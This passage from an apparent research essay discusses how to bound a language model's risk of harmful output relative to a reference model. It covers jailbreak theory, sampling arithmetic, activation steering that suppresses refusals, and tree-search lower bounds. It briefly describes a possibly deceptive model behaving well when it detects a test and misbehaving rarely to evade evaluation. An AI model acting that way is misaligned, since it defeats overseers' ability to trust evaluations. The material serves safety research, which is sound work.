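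The theorem holds only under its assumptions, so a comment on the LessWrong post *jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment* goes too far in treating it as solid proof that developers can make jailbreaking harder but never stop it. The bad writer has to stay bad after every possible prompt, and the model has to treat every sentence as evidence about a single writer who never changes. A model that ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence at random 1% of the time violates the second assumption, and no prompt can make it worse. A model that has learned to disregard suspicious passages also violates that assumption. *Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions, with an attacker who can shift the model's output distribution by a limited amount. There too, a jailbreak is likely to exist only if the model isn't already concentrated in an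 extremely safe region.

The argument is still useful for choosing a reference. A model that has learned to hide a bad writer is riskier than one that never learned from such a writer. The argument may also explain why one prompt can raise the baseline for many models, because the evidence is in the prompt and models trained on similar text will interpret it similarly. A reference that never sees the prompt, like VALID's guide model, avoids this attack but can't use the prompt as context.

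### How could anyone know p(U)?

The most direct way to bound the reference's risk is to sample it many times and find no harm. If the true risk is u, the chance of n clean answers is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives u ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To certify that the deployed model's risk is at most one in a million with a ratio bound of R = 8, a tester must show that the reference's risk is at most one in 8 million. This takes about 24 million clean answers for a single prompt. Drawing a new prompt each time would certify only the average risk over that mix of prompts.

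Testing the deployed model directly would take only 3 million samples, and using a reference takes eight times as many. The reference can still be worth testing because it can serve many later models. More importantly, passing a test is weak evidence that a possibly deceptive model is safe. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that such a model might behave well whenever it detects signs of a test, or might misbehave so rarely that it passes testing and does harm only over a much longer period of use. There is less reason to suspect a small reference with known training data of deception. Whichever model is tested, though, sampling can't reveal a flaw that the tester doesn't recognise.

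Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they reweight draws from an unsafe version of the model. They make this version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They then bring it closer to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities, or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. They use 10% of the requests to search for the settings that should give the most precise estimates. On the five models they tested, estimates from 1,000 reweighted draws generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones.

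These figures are estimates, not upper bounds. They are correct on average, but if the model gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never writes, a typical run misses those answers and gives a figure that is too low. Ten thousand ordinary draws are too few to check an estimate of 5 in a trillion. The method needs the model's weights, and the tests covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length first.

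The same estimates can help forecast the riskiest request a model will receive. If one request in 10,000 has a risk above some threshold, there is a 63% chance that 10,000 requests will include at least one such request. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This works for requests of the same kind, but not when an attacker invents a new kind.

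Nazeri and colleagues obtain a bound that holds with certainty, but it is a lower bound on the risk rather than an upper one. They treat all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and search it for harmful text, favouring branches that are probable and where the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful answers. Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so they add the whole branch's probability to a running total. As long as the judge that labels text as harmful is right, the true risk can't be lower than this total, because the search can miss harmful branches but can't invent them. In the main experiments the judge was a short list of forbidden words.

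The upper limits come from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method based on ordinary samples, at 95% confidence. Both methods had a budget of 1,000 tokens. The results are for two requests for the ingredients of an explosive, at temperature 1 and with each token drawn from the ten most likely.

| Model | Risk is at least | Risk is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 in 10 million | 5.2% |
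| Phi-4 | 2 in 100 trillion | 26.4% |

The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens cover few answers. For 12 clean answers, the formula gives an upper limit of 26.4%. More samples would lower the limits according to the rule of three, except that the two-sided interval is slightly stricter and needs about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. A ratio bound needs the upper limits in the last column, because a lower bound can never show that a reference is safe. It can only show that a reference is too dangerous to use, as it would here if the developer required a baseline of one in a billion from Llama.

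For very short outputs, the two limits can be equal. If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", the model's probabilities give p(U) exactly, without sampling. For longer outputs, the Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate risk from a model's internal structure without having to find a bad case. If a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active 1% of the time, the estimate would be 10⁻⁴⁰. This assumes the features are independent, and the estimate can be badly wrong if they aren't. The organisation gives the example of two layers of a network that compute the same complicated yes-or-no function. Their results always agree, but an estimate that treats them as independent gives agreement only half the time. At the time of writing, the organisation's methods had not outperformed importance sampling, the kind of reweighting that Angell and colleagues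 use.

### Harms that no single answer contains

Some harms would remain even if p(U) were known exactly, because they come from the pattern across many answers and no single answer is harmful. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and the reference approves 60% of applications from each of two equally qualified groups. With R = 1.5, the deployed model may approve up to 90% of one group and refuse up to 60% of the other, which leaves 40% approved. The gap between the groups can grow from zero to 50 percentage points, even though each decision looks reasonable on its own. A total variation bound of 0.01 on every prompt limits the gap to 2 points.

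The same holds for average tone, because a total variation bound also limits changes in average scores. When slanted treatment is spread over many answers, total variation gives the more informative guarantee per answer.

This reverses if the bound covers all the answers together. Suppose the reference recommends each of two companies half the time, independently for each user. Over 10,000 answers, the chance that one company gets more than 55% of the recommendations is about one in 10²³. A ratio bound of 8 on the whole batch keeps that chance below one in 10²², while a total variation bound of 0.01 on the batch would allow the slant 1% of the time. But a factor of 8 spread evenly over 10,000 answers is only about 1.0002 per answer, so the model could hardly differ from the reference.

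If the reference is slanted, the total variation bound also limits how much the deployed model can correct the slant. When the reference favours one company 60% of the time, δ = 0.01 means the deployed model must still favour it at least 59% of the time. A ratio bound with R = 1.25 lets the deployed model restore an even split, but also lets it raise the favoured company's share to 75%.
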